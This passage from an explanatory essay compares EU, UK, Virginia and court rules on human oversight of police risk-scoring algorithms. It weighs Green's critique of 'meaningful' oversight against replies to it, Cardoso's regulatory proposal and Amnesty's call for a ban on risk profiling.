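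These oversight duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had come into force. The amendment did not postpone the existing Article 5 ban on predicting crime from profiling alone.

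### Britain and Virginia

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test to a police decision must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The rules have been in force since February 2026, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The act also relaxed an earlier rule that police needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision by computer alone. They now need that authority, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about race or health. In other cases they must tell the person about the decision and allow them to contest it and ask for human intervention. They can withhold these safeguards if necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision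 as soon as practicable.

A British force can therefore either involve a human meaningfully from the start or accept that the computer decided and offer human intervention afterwards. The second option is of little use to people who never learn that a decision was made about them. John Pegram, for example, needed solicitors to find out that he was on Avon and Somerset's offender app.

Virginia's law, in force since July 2025, covers decisions about bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. It requires a human decision-maker to be involved but doesn't specify how much that person has to contribute. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits.

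In an invented case, a police force's software gives a man called Dan a high risk score for robbery because of his age, address and associates. An officer looks at the score for ten seconds and orders weekly visits to his home. The table shows how the rules differ by applying the reasoning behind each one to Dan, although some of them wouldn't cover a police visit.

| Rule | Would the officer's approval be enough? |
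|---|---|
| Virginia's 2025 law | Probably, because a human took part |
| Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive | Yes on a literal reading, but perhaps not if courts apply the SCHUFA ruling to police |
| UK's 2025 act | Probably not, so Dan would be entitled to the safeguards if the visits affected him seriously enough |
| *Loomis* | Only if the officer could give other good reasons for the visits |
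| Passenger-data ruling | No, because the officer found no grounds for reasonable suspicion |
| German ruling | No, unless police knew of an identifiable danger before running the software |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | No, because no verifiable fact linked Dan to a crime |

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. Green, who also ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect.

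He argues against "meaningful" oversight by challenging each of its usual requirements. The first is that people must be free to disagree with the algorithm, but American judges already are, and they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool would release. The second is that people should understand how the algorithm works, but explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. The third is that people should avoid depending on the algorithm, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. In London, police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

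Green thinks a deeper difficulty is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Finding those mistakes can be harder than making the prediction.

To detect rubber-stamping, some guidance treats a decision as automated if people override the computer too rarely. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, the state's corrections department expected staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. But the override rate alone is a poor measure of whether staff improve on the tool's predictions. Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no prediction in 80 of 100 cases and staff reverse ten of its predictions. The number of right predictions rises to 88 if nine of the reversals are right, but falls to 76 if only three are.

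Green also argues that human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad tools. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than people, then answer critics by pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for the system's failure. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and said the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Green places more of the responsibility on the chief and the technology companies, who introduced a system known to be less accurate for black faces in a majority-black city.

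The leaders had more to answer for than the chief admitted. But a detective using the same software could still have asked Williams where he had been, and blaming the detective for not asking doesn't reduce the leaders' share of the blame. Green's examples also don't show that oversight laws cause agencies to blame their staff, since agencies may well do so without such laws.

The *Loomis* ruling is one of Green's main examples of confused thinking about oversight. He argues that showing a judge a score is pointless if it can only confirm the sentence the judge would have given anyway, and that a score meant to improve sentences must change some of them. A defender of the ruling could reply that the facts often support more than one decision. A judge with good reasons for either weekly or monthly meetings with a probation officer could use the score to choose between them, and the court expressly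 allowed scores to inform such conditions. This reply doesn't work for the choice between prison and probation, because the court said the score must not determine that.

### Proof and public approval before use

Green wants to replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a written case for using an algorithm and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it.

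The agency would first have to show that the proposed use did not cross a "red line". Green would include police facial recognition among the uses that governments should ban however accurate they become. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far good evidence supports the algorithm. Green's proposal then assigns these roles:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
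|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the two together. Researchers would start with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then test the staff who would use the tool. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the results after adopting the tool. Green found no existing policy that required such tests before deployment.

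As an example of public approval, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting before voting. American state and federal agencies could instead follow the procedure for making regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they have taken the comments into account.

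Such a process would probably have exposed problems in several police systems much earlier. Chicago's police would have had to explain what officers should do about a high score. Bristol's authorities would have had to find out whether social workers used the child-exploitation scores sensibly. Their report might have survived even though the source code was lost.

### Replies to Green

Green's proposal holds algorithms to a stricter standard than unaided human judgement. When the evidence on a tool is uncertain, his default is to let people decide alone, without requiring proof that they decide well. But tools generally predict offending better than unstructured judgement does, and in Green's own experiment with Chen, seeing the score improved people's predictions. Using a tool may therefore be better than not using one, even if the people overseeing it miss many of its errors.

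Waiting for proof can also do harm, because inexperienced officers may have to assess victims without a fixed list of questions until a force has finished its tests. A limited trial might be a good compromise, especially if the score can increase a victim's protection but not reduce it.

Green argues that a weaker predictor can't supervise a stronger one, but he overlooks that the two may have different information. Extra information seems to have helped the screeners in Allegheny County resist many of their software's errors. Green acknowledges this finding but gives it little weight beside the many studies with contrary results. He also accepts that better design may improve oversight, for example by having people make an initial decision before they see the algorithm's. A law that required this step and access to the original file would be more useful than a general demand for meaningful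 involvement.

Accuracy isn't the only reason to want a human decision. A judge who predicts no better than COMPAS can still hear Loomis's side, decide what he deserves and give reasons that another court can review. Green accepts that some decisions need individual judgement. He objects to treating the judge's presence as a remedy for a bad tool, and lawmakers can require a human decision without making that mistake.

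Public approval also has weaknesses. Voters may approve a tool whose false alarms fall mainly on an unpopular minority, and elected councillors may understand its error rates no better than the officers who use it. Red lines would help, but courts may be better placed to draw them than a council that wants to look tough on crime. Germany's constitutional court, for example, overturned laws that elected parliaments had passed.

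Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) agrees that a separate law for each technology would be impractical. She proposes one general legal framework, a regulator with real powers, and funding only for forces that can show a tool is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. Her proposal would keep Green's demand for evidence without requiring a public vote on every tool.

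Cardoso adds that a human must both make the decisions and bear the liability, but Green would presumably ask which human. The officer who approved a score is usually the easiest person to identify, but the chief constable chose the tool and set the officer's workload. Holding only the officer liable would create the moral crumple zone that Green warns about.

### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International wants governments to stop using automated risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare. Its report of 11 June, described in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), argues that the tools turn existing discrimination into suspicion of particular people. Sweden suspended one such system in November 2025, after investigations found that it had wrongly and disproportionately flagged marginalised groups for benefit fraud checks.

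Amnesty also argues that the data needed to predict an individual's crimes doesn't and can't exist, and that human behaviour is inherently impossible to determine in advance. This goes too far if it means the scores contain no information, since people with high scores offend more often than people with low ones. But Amnesty's objection doesn't depend on the scores being worthless, because an accurate score can still lead police to suspect someone who has done nothing, especially if they already watch that person closely.

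The proposed ban is broader than Article 5 of the AI Act, which still allows predictions that aren't based solely on profiling or personality traits. It is also simpler to enforce, because nobody would have to decide whether an officer's involvement was meaningful. The main drawback is that officers would still form opinions about who is dangerous. Some would rely on the same prejudices that Amnesty finds in the data, and there would be no scores for an auditor to compare.

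A ban would also need to define clearly which systems it covers. VioGén resembles the profiling that Amnesty opposes, but its main purpose is to protect women who have already reported violence.
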